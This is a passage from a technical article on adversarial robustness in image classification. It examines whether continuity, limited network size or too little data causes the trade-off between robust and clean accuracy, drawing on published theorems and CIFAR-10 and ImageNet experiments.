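Those figures cover only pictures in the data set, and smaller changes can alter what a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites a change of 16/255 that makes an ImageNet picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. It also cites changes of 32/255 that blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), an attack of 16/255 erases the curb beside a bobsled and adds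 faint shapes to the white background.

If we count such altered pictures as members of the other class, the classes are at most 32/255 apart on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 apart on ImageNet. Half of each distance, 16/255 and 8/255 respectively, is still twice the usual budget. These examples leave considerably less room for a classifier that is both robust and accurate, but they do not rule one out. Even smaller changes may also be meaningful, however.

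### Finding the function

Even if the distributions are separated and a robust score exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues' own robust networks lost accuracy on test pictures. Béthune and colleagues found that the choice of loss strongly affects what a network with limited slope learns.

Part of the difficulty is the number of examples that robustness requires. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that some linear classifier separates by a margin larger than the attack. For every learning method, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust loss after $n$ examples is at least of the order of $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of input values. The number of examples needed for clean accuracy does not grow with $d$. A learner can therefore have more than enough data for accuracy but too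 little for robustness, even though a perfect robust linear classifier exists.

Network size can also be an obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) constructs pairs of classes that a linear classifier can separate and that lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. For attacks smaller than $\varepsilon$ by a fixed factor, the robust error on new inputs stays above a positive constant unless the network's size is at least on the order of $(2\varepsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with $d = 3{,}072$ and a measured separation of $2\varepsilon = 0.212$, this bound is about $10^{345}$, up to an unknown constant factor. Robust accuracy on the training set alone requires a far smaller network. The bound describes a worst case, and real images must be much easier to classify robustly, since networks of ordinary size already withstand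 attacks on three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test set.

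## The view that networks are too small or data too few

Training may fail to produce a continuous score that is both robust and accurate, even if one exists. The network may have too few adjustable weights to represent it, which causes approximation error, or the training set may have too few examples to identify it, which causes estimation error.

Continuity would cause approximation error too, so we need to keep it apart from the effect of size. Let $f_C$ be the best continuous score of any size, or one as close to the best as we like. Then

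$$R_\varepsilon(f_H)-R_\varepsilon(f^*)=\underbrace{R_\varepsilon(f_H)-R_\varepsilon(f_C)}_{\text{limited size}}+\underbrace{R_\varepsilon(f_C)-R_\varepsilon(f^*)}_{\text{continuity}}.$$

A larger network can reduce the size term but not the continuity term, and Barati and colleagues' argument is about the continuity term alone.

### Classifiers too simple to be robust

Soon after the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers blamed them on inflexible classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates the idea with small square pictures that contain a vertical line in one class and a horizontal line in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in the vertical-line pictures and darker by $a$ in the horizontal-line pictures.

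A linear classifier can separate these classes perfectly by adding up the pixel values, but this relies on the faint difference in brightness and ignores the direction of the line. For pictures with $d$ pixels, an $\ell_2$ change of length $\sqrt d\,a$ reverses its answer, and no other perfectly accurate linear classifier is more robust on average. With 5-by-5 pictures and $a=0.01$, that length is 0.05. Pictures of different classes are at least 2.8 apart, so a classifier based on the direction of the line could withstand changes of almost 1.4. Fawzi and colleagues show that, on 2-by-2 pictures, a quadratic polynomial of the pixel values already captures the direction. Linear and quadratic scores are both continuous, so the difference in robustness comes from the quadratic classifier's greater flexibility.

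Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, applies this idea to the trade-off itself. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 10,000 features, the sum of the features has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 5,000, which is practically always enough to reverse the sign. A linear classifier that uses fewer features is less exposed but also less accurate. For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

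$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge1,$$

where $\gamma$ depends only on the budget. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error therefore approaches 100%.

The trade-off disappears if the classifier first rounds every feature to $-1$ or $+1$, because rounding undoes the attack. Clean and robust accuracy are then both 97.7%. A continuous function works just as well as rounding, so this result does not support Barati and colleagues. If we double each feature and cut the result off at $-1$ and $+1$, every attacked feature also returns to its original value, and the slope of this function is never more than 2. The linear classifiers fail because they lack the capacity to compute such a function.

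A classifier needs little capacity to cut off features, but it needs a great deal to be robust in Nakkiran's second construction. The input is a string $z$ of bits and one small number that reveals the label $g(z)$. No program can predict $g$ noticeably better than chance without exponential running time. An ordinary classifier can read the label off the small number, but an attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ from $z$.

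### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put a figure on the capacity that smoothness requires. Take $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions with noisy labels between $-1$ and 1, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of the label for a given input. Suppose a function $f$ with $p$ weights fits the labels so closely that its mean squared error is at least $\kappa$ below $\sigma^2$, which means that it has fitted some of the noise. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

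$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

with the slope measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. About $n$ weights are enough to fit $n$ labels somehow, but the slope is then of the order of $\sqrt d$. A fit whose slope does not grow with the dimension takes about $nd$ weights.

The law has three assumptions:

1. The weights are bounded by a polynomial in $n$ and $d$, and small changes in them change the function only slightly.
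2. The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that every function of slope $L$ is nearly constant on most inputs, and differs from its mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$ for some constant $c$.
3. The labels are noisy, so $\sigma^2>0$.

A rough version of the proof shows why the bound depends on the input dimension $d$. Suppose the labels are random signs. By isoperimetry, a function with slope at most $L$ cannot often be close to both $+1$ and $-1$. At least one of these two events has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$ per input, so the function matches all $n$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ bounded weights contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, if we ignore logarithmic factors. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$,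 which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for two standard training sets, on a scale where the data have a diameter of about 1.

| Number of weights $p$ | MNIST ($n=60{,}000$, $d=784$) | CIFAR-10 ($n=50{,}000$, $d=3{,}072$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 21.7 | 39.2 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| 10 million | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 100 million | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The factor $\kappa/\sigma$ lowers these figures. Since $\kappa$ cannot exceed $\sigma^2$, the factor is at most $\sigma$. If we treat the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network as label noise, $\sigma$ is about 0.14 for labels of $\pm1$, and the figure for a million weights falls from 12.4 to 1.7.

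The constants in the law weaken it much further. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) works them out. For CIFAR-10 and a million weights, with $c=1$ and everything else chosen to make the bound as large as possible, the required slope is only 0.012. Peter's theorem also needs $\kappa\ge0.78$ to hold with 99% confidence for 50,000 examples, but the noise in CIFAR-10 allows a $\kappa$ of only about 0.02. Peter did not optimise the constants, so the true requirement may be much higher. Still, the law supports a claim about how slope scales with size, and the figures in the table are not proven minimums for real networks.

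Bubeck and Sellke also show that a continuous function with enough parameters can always fit the training data smoothly. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so we can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training point and add up the bumps. The sum fits any set of labels with a bounded slope. Specifying it takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, which are the training set itself. The obstacle to a smooth fit is therefore too few parameters, not continuity. But this function is zero at almost every new input, so it is useless as a classifier. The law only concerns fitting the training data smoothly, and a smooth fit need not be accurate on new data. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

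### Applying the law to real pictures

For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke compare their law of robustness with earlier experiments by Madry and co-workers. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights, and reached about 95% at around three million. The number of training images $n$ times the number of pixels $d$ is 47 million, well above either figure. Bubeck and Sellke therefore replace $d$ with an *effective dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts one to ten million weights.

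For ImageNet, they guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 input values. From this they predict that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion weights, far more than robust networks had at the time, and suggest that robust ImageNet networks did not exist simply because nobody had built large enough ones. They call this discussion highly speculative, and the prediction is very sensitive to the effective dimension. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which with their count of 14 million pictures gives only 560 million weights. Wang and colleagues' transformer has a billion, and attacks still succeed on 29% of pictures. If the lower estimate is right, a shortage of weights alone doesn't explain those failures.

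Pictures may also fail to satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove that for any bounded data

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\kappa\sqrt{n/p}.$$

This bound leaves open the possibility that about $n$ weights are enough. They consider this consistent with the observation that a network with about a million weights can robustly fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

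Wu, Huang and Zhang also prove that the slope must be at least of the order of $\kappa\,n^{1/d}$ for any function, however many weights it has. This is because $n$ points in a bounded region cannot all stay far apart, and noise gives some close neighbours different labels. A larger network therefore cannot remove the loss of accuracy that comes from limiting the slope. For CIFAR-10, however, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, and even fifty million pictures would raise it only to 1.006. In high dimensions, the bound is far too weak to explain any loss of accuracy.

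Peter relaxes isoperimetry in another way, to a weaker form of concentration, and keeps the factor $d$ provided that the number of weights is at most about 16 times the number of examples. For networks with one score per class, Peter's lower bound doesn't weaken as the number of classes grows if we measure the overall slope by the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of the scores. For two-layer networks, Peter reports that Shmalo proved the law in July 2026 up to one logarithmic factor, without any limit on the size of the weights.

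All of these laws concern the slope of a score, and we can rescale a score without changing a single label. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues therefore replace the slope with the average distance $S$ between an input and the classifier's decision boundary. They consider a finite set of classifiers and let $p$ be the logarithm of their number, which corresponds roughly to a number of weights. Suppose that $p\ge n$ and that even the best classifier in the set makes some errors on new data. If a classifier's error on the training set is at least $\kappa$ below that best error, then with high probability

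$$S\;\lesssim\;\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

apart from constants and a term that matters little when $d$ is large. Fitting the training data while keeping inputs at a fixed average distance from the boundary thus takes about $nd$ weights, as in the original law. The proof needs mild conditions on the decision regions, and without them the requirement drops to about $n\sqrt d$.

This result also covers intrinsically discontinuous classifiers, such as quantised networks, whose values change only in steps, so giving up continuity does not remove the need for a large network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that stability increased with both network width and test accuracy.

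### Separated classes can need enormous networks

The exponential lower bound on network size in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* applies to robustness on new inputs. Li, Jin and colleagues also prove there that $Nd$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to robustly fit any $N$ training examples in $d$ dimensions if their classes are far enough apart. For CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is about 150 million.

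The construction behind the exponential bound resembles Nakkiran's second construction. Li and colleagues place points on a regular grid in all coordinates except the last, with $K$ positions per coordinate, and assign an arbitrary label to each of the $K^{d-1}$ points. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below ½ for the other. A linear classifier needs only this coordinate, but an attacker can set it to ½ everywhere, so a robust classifier has to store the labels of the grid points. The *VC dimension* of a class of networks is the largest number of points that the networks can label in every possible way. It grows only polynomially with the number of weights, so the network must be exponentially large to label nearly all the grid points correctly.

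The grid keeps points with different labels well apart, so the continuous score that Yang and colleagues build from distances is robust and accurate at every point. Any error a smaller network makes in this example therefore comes entirely from its size.

Photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$, a network of size roughly exponential in $k$ is enough under some conditions on the surface, and that some classes need exponential size. Such a network may be practical for $k=10$ but is not for $k=100$.

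### How robust training can need more examples

A large enough network can still learn the wrong function if several functions fit the training examples. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which a single predictor has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. Adversarial training on a finite sample nevertheless lowers clean accuracy. The loss is convex, so training does not get stuck in a poor local minimum.

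Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain the mechanism with linear regression. In a numerical version of their example, the true rule is $y=x_1+x_3$, and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$ with label 1. Many weight vectors fit this example, and the method picks the shortest, $(0,0,1)$. The only error in this vector is that it gives $x_1$ no weight.

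If we now add an altered version of the example, $(1,1,0)$, whose correct label is also 1, the shortest vector that fits both is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The weight on $x_1$ has improved, but the weight on $x_2$ is now ½ when it should be 0. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 10, the addition raises the clean squared error from 1 to $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot10=2.75$.

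The true rule fits the added example perfectly. The harm comes from the preference for short weight vectors, which treats a wrong weight on $x_2$ as no worse than a wrong weight on $x_1$, although the first adds ten times as much error on new inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that added examples cannot raise the clean error if all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the examples are varied enough to determine every weight. In this account, more data removes the trade-off.

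Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. This seems to conflict with Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few and hurt it on the full data sets. Both patterns can occur in the same problem. Raghunathan and colleagues describe work by Min and co-workers in which, under attacks too weak to change the true label, the gap first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to nothing. A gap that grows over some range of training set sizes therefore does not prove that robustness and accuracy permanently conflict.

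The same analysis suggests a remedy called *robust self-training*. An ordinary network labels a large collection of unlabelled pictures, and a second network then trains robustly on these pictures and the original ones. The unlabelled pictures keep the robust network close to the ordinary one on typical inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures, the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture throughout and a budget of 8/255.

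| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. The last row should be compared with ordinary training on the same pictures, which puts the loss of clean accuracy at 4.6 points, down from 7.9. Neither the size nor the continuity of the network changed, so a shortage of data must have caused the part of the loss that disappeared. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method removes the loss entirely for linear regression, but their proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data. The remaining 4.6 points could therefore come from too few pictures or from some other cause.

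### Training accuracy against test accuracy

Yang and colleagues looked for estimation error directly by comparing accuracy on training and test pictures. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 0.031 and a ten-step PGD attack, and included a test of *dropout*, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to discourage overfitting. The robust training accuracy in the table is the robust test accuracy plus the gap they report.

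| Training | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | Robust, training set | Robust, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| Adversarial, dropout | 99.71% | 85.20% | 87.12% | 43.07% |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$, dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

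The adversarially trained network is 10.3 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean test pictures but only 0.16 points less accurate on the training pictures. Its robust accuracy is 49.94 points higher on the training set than on the test set. So nearly all of the trade-off in this experiment appears on new pictures.

Dropout narrowed the robust gap to 44.05 points for adversarial training and from 42.65 to 26.49 points for TRADES. Most of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on the training set, though Yang and colleagues read it as better generalisation. With adversarial training, clean test accuracy rose by 1.7 points but robust test accuracy fell slightly. With TRADES, clean test accuracy rose by 0.2 points and robust test accuracy by 3.7. The benefit was clearer on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.68%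 to 93.05% and its robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%.

High training accuracy is evidence against approximation error. If continuity or limited size kept every network in the hypothesis class from classifying CIFAR-10 pictures robustly, we would expect many failures on the training set too. The adversarially trained network is continuous and has a fixed size, yet it fails under attack on only about 7% of the training pictures.

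However, this evidence is not conclusive, because a flexible network can fit 50,000 pictures without coming close to a good classifier for all possible pictures, as in Li and colleagues' construction. To tell the two errors apart, we have to add data, because with enough data any approximation error also shows up on the training set.

Results on a larger data set suggest a mixture of causes. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean test accuracy from 93.47% to 90.33%, a loss of 3.1 points. It also lowered clean training accuracy from 97.72% to 96.22%, so nearly half of the loss was present on the training images. A failure to generalise cannot explain that half, which could come from a network that is too small, incomplete optimisation or a real conflict between robustness and accuracy.

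### How robust accuracy grows with data and compute

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that in the worst case, the data needed for robust classification grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They draw all inputs but one from $\{-1,+1\}$ and let an arbitrary function of these inputs determine the label. The remaining input reveals the label but is tiny. An accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but a training set covers only a small share of the input combinations. With 50,000 training examples, 23 inputs are enough to keep any learning method's robust accuracy, averaged over all such functions, below 51%, which is little better than guessing.

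They also prove that if some classifier withstands $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size $\delta$, then $37\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy against attacks of size $\delta/2$. For CIFAR-10's dimension $d$ and $\delta = 27/255$, this is more than $10^{3073}$ images, so the guarantee has no practical value.

Prach and Lampert tested how much data matters for real images by training on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes while holding total computation fixed. Their networks were designed to have a slope of at most 1, which let them certify robustness, here against $\ell_2$ changes of 36/255. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five points. More computation on the same data also helped, but much less, and its benefit levelled off. Because the architecture stayed the same, the gains from extra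 images measure estimation error, and neither continuity nor the slope limit can explain them.

One of their networks reached 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. If accuracy rose five points with each doubling of the training data, reaching 90% would take about fifty times as many images. The real number would be higher, because the gains have to shrink as accuracy nears its maximum, as they do on MNIST.

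Prach and Lampert also checked whether these networks were simply too small. They trained them for 3,000 passes through the data, without the usual random alterations of the training pictures, and the networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly. One network had almost perfect certified training accuracy even for changes of size 1, seven times the usual budget, but it did much worse on test pictures. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but expect that much larger training sets would require larger networks.

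Prach and Lampert also looked for tiny but informative features like the one in their theorem. They split CIFAR-10 pictures into *principal components*, directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The components after the first 512 contain only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network that used them alone reached about 85% test accuracy. An ordinary network that used only the first 16, which contain about 72% of the variance, reached about 43%. When they removed only components 17 to 512, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

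These results bring the data-shortage view close to that of Tsipras and colleagues, since an ordinary network can gain accuracy from small features that a robust network must ignore. The two views differ on whether the larger features contain enough information to make up for the loss. If they do, a robust network needs more examples to learn to use them, and the trade-off shrinks with data; otherwise, some of the trade-off remains even with more data.

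*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) approaches the same question with scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from the scale of training, for attacks limited in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. By Prach and Lampert's summary, matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take far more computation than training recent large language models. On that estimate, scaling up today's methods is not a practical way to close the gap, even if nothing rules out a robust and accurate network in principle.

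Accuracy can grow slowly and still have a limit set by continuity, as long as that limit is above the accuracies reached so far. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising when they used all 50,000 training images, and it rose further when they added generated images.

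## Does continuity by itself force any error?

Continuity by itself does not limit accuracy if we measure accuracy by counting wrong labels. Continuous scores can come as close as we like to the lowest clean error of any classifier, and also to the lowest robust error. Experiments in which accuracy is still rising cannot rule out a limit set by continuity, but a proof can. A positive continuity bias does not contradict these results, because it does not measure how many mistakes a classifier makes.

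### One jump, three losses

The step target $t$ from the earlier example jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A continuous score $h$ stays close to $a=h(0)$ for inputs just to either side of zero, so its worst-case loss is at least the larger of the losses that $a$ has against the two labels.

- For the squared loss $(h-t)^2$, this is the larger of $(a-1)^2$ and $(a+1)^2$, which is never below 1.
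- For the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-th})$, it is the larger of $\ln(1+e^{-a})$ and $\ln(1+e^{a})$, which is never below $\ln 2$.
- The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The score $h(x)=x$ gives every input the right label if we count a score of zero as positive, so the worst-case loss is 0.

| Loss | Lowest worst-case loss of a continuous score | Average loss of a continuous score with slope 100 |
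|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 0.0033 |
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.0082 |
| 0–1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the score for the squared loss rises from −1 to +1 between −0.01 and 0.01 and is constant elsewhere. The score for the other two losses is $100x$. Using a steeper score reduces only the averages.

The worst-case squared and logistic losses each give the same continuity bias for every two-label problem on a connected domain, however easy or hard, because points with opposite labels always lie arbitrarily close together somewhere. A score of 0 everywhere attains this bias under both losses, although it does not depend on the input. *Differences of bounded semi-continuous functions, I* gives the general rule behind the squared-loss result. The smallest possible maximum deviation of a continuous function from a bounded one depends only on how much the bounded function oscillates near single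 points, and some continuous function attains it. For labels of ±1, this deviation is half the jump between the labels, or 1.

Even the 0–1 value depends on whether we count a score of zero as an error. If we do, every continuous score that is correct at every negative input is wrong at the input zero, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 1 because of that single input, which has probability zero.

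If the classes do not touch, the continuity bias is zero under all three losses. Barati and colleagues note that in adversarial training the domain is commonly a union of balls around the training pictures. Yang and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes to be at least 0.212 apart, so after attacks of size 0.031 they are still at least 0.15 apart. For any two classes, a continuous score with slope 67 can therefore be at least 5 on all attacked pictures of one class and at most −5 on those of the other. Its worst-case logistic loss is 0.007, and multiplying the score by a large enough constant brings the loss as close to zero as we like. The bias is positive only if the domain also includes the points where the two labels meet, which here are neither training pictures nor attacked versions of them.

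### Worst-case and average approximation

Barati and colleagues' argument about convergence rests on the uniform limit theorem, by which a uniform limit $h$ of continuous functions $h_n$ is continuous. The proof splits the change in $h$ between two nearby points into three parts:

$$|h(x')-h(x)|\le|h(x')-h_n(x')|+|h_n(x')-h_n(x)|+|h_n(x)-h(x)|.$$

Uniform convergence makes the outer terms small at all points at once, and the continuity of $h_n$ makes the middle term small when $x'$ is close to $x$. But continuous scores need not approach ±1 labels uniformly, since a score of 0.001 gives the same label as a score of 1.

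By Lusin's theorem, for any measurable target $t$, any probability distribution on the inputs and any $\eta>0$, there is a continuous function that equals $t$ except on a set of probability less than $\eta$. ("Measurable" is a mild technical condition that every practical classifier meets.) If $t$ is the Bayes classifier, the continuous function's clean error exceeds the Bayes error by less than $\eta$. If we also clip its values to $[-1, 1]$, its average squared distance from $t$ is less than $4\eta$. Continuity therefore adds no approximation error to the clean risk.

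The same holds for scores with a bounded slope, provided that the bound can be as high as necessary. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) uses Lipschitz functions that approximate a given function in the mean, so that $\int|h-\tilde h|\,d\mathbb Q$ is below any chosen $\delta$. One way to build such functions is

$$h_L(x)=\inf_y\big(h(y)+L\|x-y\|\big),$$

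which has slope at most $L$. If $h$ is −1 up to and including zero and +1 beyond it, $h_L$ stays at −1 up to zero, climbs with slope $L$ and reaches +1 at $2/L$. The interval on which it differs from $h$ shrinks as $L$ grows.

The exceptional set in Lusin's theorem can be improbable and still lie close to every input, so the theorem does not settle whether continuity forces robust error. Suppose all inputs between 0 and 1 belong to the positive class, and a continuous score is positive except in 100 evenly spaced dips with a total length of 0.001. Its clean error is 0.1%, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can reach a dip from anywhere, so its robust error is 100%. The remaining question is whether a continuous score can avoid such failures.

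### A continuous score for every decision region

Let $A$ be the region that some two-class classifier labels positive and $A^c$ the rest of the input space. The attacker can move an input by any distance less than $\varepsilon$, so the possible results form an *open ball*, one without its outer edge. Write $A^\varepsilon$ for the set of points closer than $\varepsilon$ to $A$. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, express the robust 0–1 risk as

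$$R_\varepsilon(A)=P_-\big(A^\varepsilon\big)+P_+\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\big),$$

where $P_-(S)$ is the probability that an input is negative and lies in the set $S$, and $P_+(S)$ is the same for positive inputs. The classifier fails on a negative input if the attacker can reach $A$ from it, and on a positive input if the attacker can reach $A^c$.

Now replace $A$ by its closure $\bar A$, which consists of $A$ and all its limit points. This never raises the robust risk, and a continuous score produces exactly this region:

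1. Every point is as far from $\bar A$ as from $A$, so $\bar A^\varepsilon=A^\varepsilon$ and the first term does not change.
2. The complement of $\bar A$ is contained in $A^c$, so the second term can only fall.
3. The score $-d(x,A)$ is at least 0 exactly when $x$ lies in $\bar A$, and by the triangle inequality its slope is at most 1.

Any two-class classifier, however irregular, can thus be replaced by a score with slope at most 1 without raising the robust risk. The score in step 3 is never positive, so it relies on counting zero as a positive label. The signed distance $d(x,A^c)-d(x,A)$ avoids this weakness because it is zero only on the boundary. It also has slope at most 1 and is non-negative on the same set $\bar A$. The boundary can be very jagged. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with slope at most 1 to reproduce the signed distance to the fourth stage of a Koch snowflake,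 a nearly fractal curve, on a grid of 160,000 pixels.

For example, suppose that all inputs between 0 and 1 are positive and equally likely, and that a classifier labels them all correctly except the single point 0.5. Its clean error is zero, but an attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.05 can push every input between 0.45 and 0.55 onto that point, so its robust error is 10%. Taking the closure of the set labeled positive corrects the label at 0.5 and brings the robust error to zero, so the discontinuous classifier is the less robust of the two.

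The regions $A$ and $\bar A$ differ only at points on the boundary of $A$, so the clean error can change only if inputs fall exactly on the boundary with positive probability. For most classifiers the boundary is negligible. But if a classifier labels inputs by whether the first pixel value is rational, the boundary is the entire input space. $\bar A$ then gives every input the same label, so the clean error can change completely. The robust error still cannot rise, because an attacker could already obtain either label from any input.

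The argument extends to any number of classes with regions $A_1,\dots,A_C$ if we give each class $i$ the score $-d(x,A_i)$ and choose the class with the largest score. If the original classifier labels a picture of class $i$ correctly under every attack, the whole open ball around the picture lies in $A_i$. Inside that ball, score $i$ is zero and all other scores are negative, since an open ball that does not intersect $A_j$ also contains none of its limit points. The new classifier therefore also labels the picture correctly under every attack.

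### Closed balls and training losses

Robust accuracy usually also counts attacks of length exactly $\varepsilon$, so the balls are closed. Bungert and colleagues chose open balls partly because closed ones raise the question of whether the robust risk is well defined. With closed balls, a continuous score might fail against attacks of length exactly $\varepsilon$ that a discontinuous classifier withstands. But Li and Telgarsky (2023) prove in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* that continuous scores can get arbitrarily close to the lowest robust 0–1 risk of any measurable function.

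To see why, we can start with the inputs of each class on which a given classifier withstands every attack. From these we can choose closed and bounded sets, $K_+$ for the positive class and $K_-$ for the negative, that contain nearly all of them. The attacked versions of each set also form a closed and bounded set, and the classifier labels those of $K_+$ positive and those of $K_-$ negative. The two attacked sets therefore don't overlap, so they are a positive distance apart, and the distance-based score of Yang and colleagues separates them. This score withstands every attack on $K_+$ and $K_-$, so among the inputs we started with, it can fail only on the few left out. Its slope is finite, though it may be large.

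Li and Telgarsky prove the same for the losses used to train networks. For any convex loss that has a continuous derivative and never increases as the score moves toward the correct side, such as the logistic loss, the lowest robust risk of continuous functions equals that of all measurable functions. The part of the approximation error due to continuity is therefore zero, leaving only the part due to limited size. This is consistent with the worst-case value of $\ln 2$, because an attacker can move any input close enough to the boundary across it. A discontinuous classifier therefore also has a high robust loss on those inputs, and it gains nothing by being confident right up to the boundary.

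A classifier with nearly the lowest possible loss can still have a high error. Li and Telgarsky give the example of two inputs with opposite labels, where an attacker can turn either input into the other. A score of zero everywhere gives both inputs the same label and is wrong half the time, which is the lowest possible error. A score slightly above zero at one input and slightly below at the other has almost the same convex loss, but the attacker can make it misclassify both. Moving the threshold between the labels away from zero fixes this. Li and Telgarsky prove more generally that, with the best threshold, a logistic robust risk within $\delta$ of its lowest possible value gives a robust error within $1.23\sqrt\delta$ of its lowest possible value. For $\delta=0.01$, that bound is about 12 percentage points.

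Training can also reach the limit in an idealised setting. For networks with one hidden layer, which are continuous, the robust logistic risk after adversarial training tends to the lowest value any measurable function can achieve as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the attack used in training always finds the worst perturbation and that training stops early, while the weights are still close to their starting values. The bound is also numerically very weak. With the attack size and the complexity of the target both set to 1, it requires about $10^{10}$ examples for an excess risk of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Continuity is therefore no barrier in principle, but we can infer little about CIFAR-10 from this result.

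Robustness favours regular decision regions. Bungert and colleagues prove a stronger form of the closure argument, in which we add to $A$ every point that is not in any open ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lying outside $A$. This fills cracks too narrow to hold such a ball. An attacker can push any negative input in such a crack into $A$, so the crack protects none of them, and it exposes the positive inputs on both sides. They conclude that, for Euclidean attacks, some classifier with the lowest robust risk has a smooth boundary, even if the Bayes classifier does not. Morris and colleagues describe a related result for small budgets, in which several classifiers share the lowest clean error and the robust classifiers approach one with the shortest boundary, where length takes the data density into account.

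### Testing Theorem III.1

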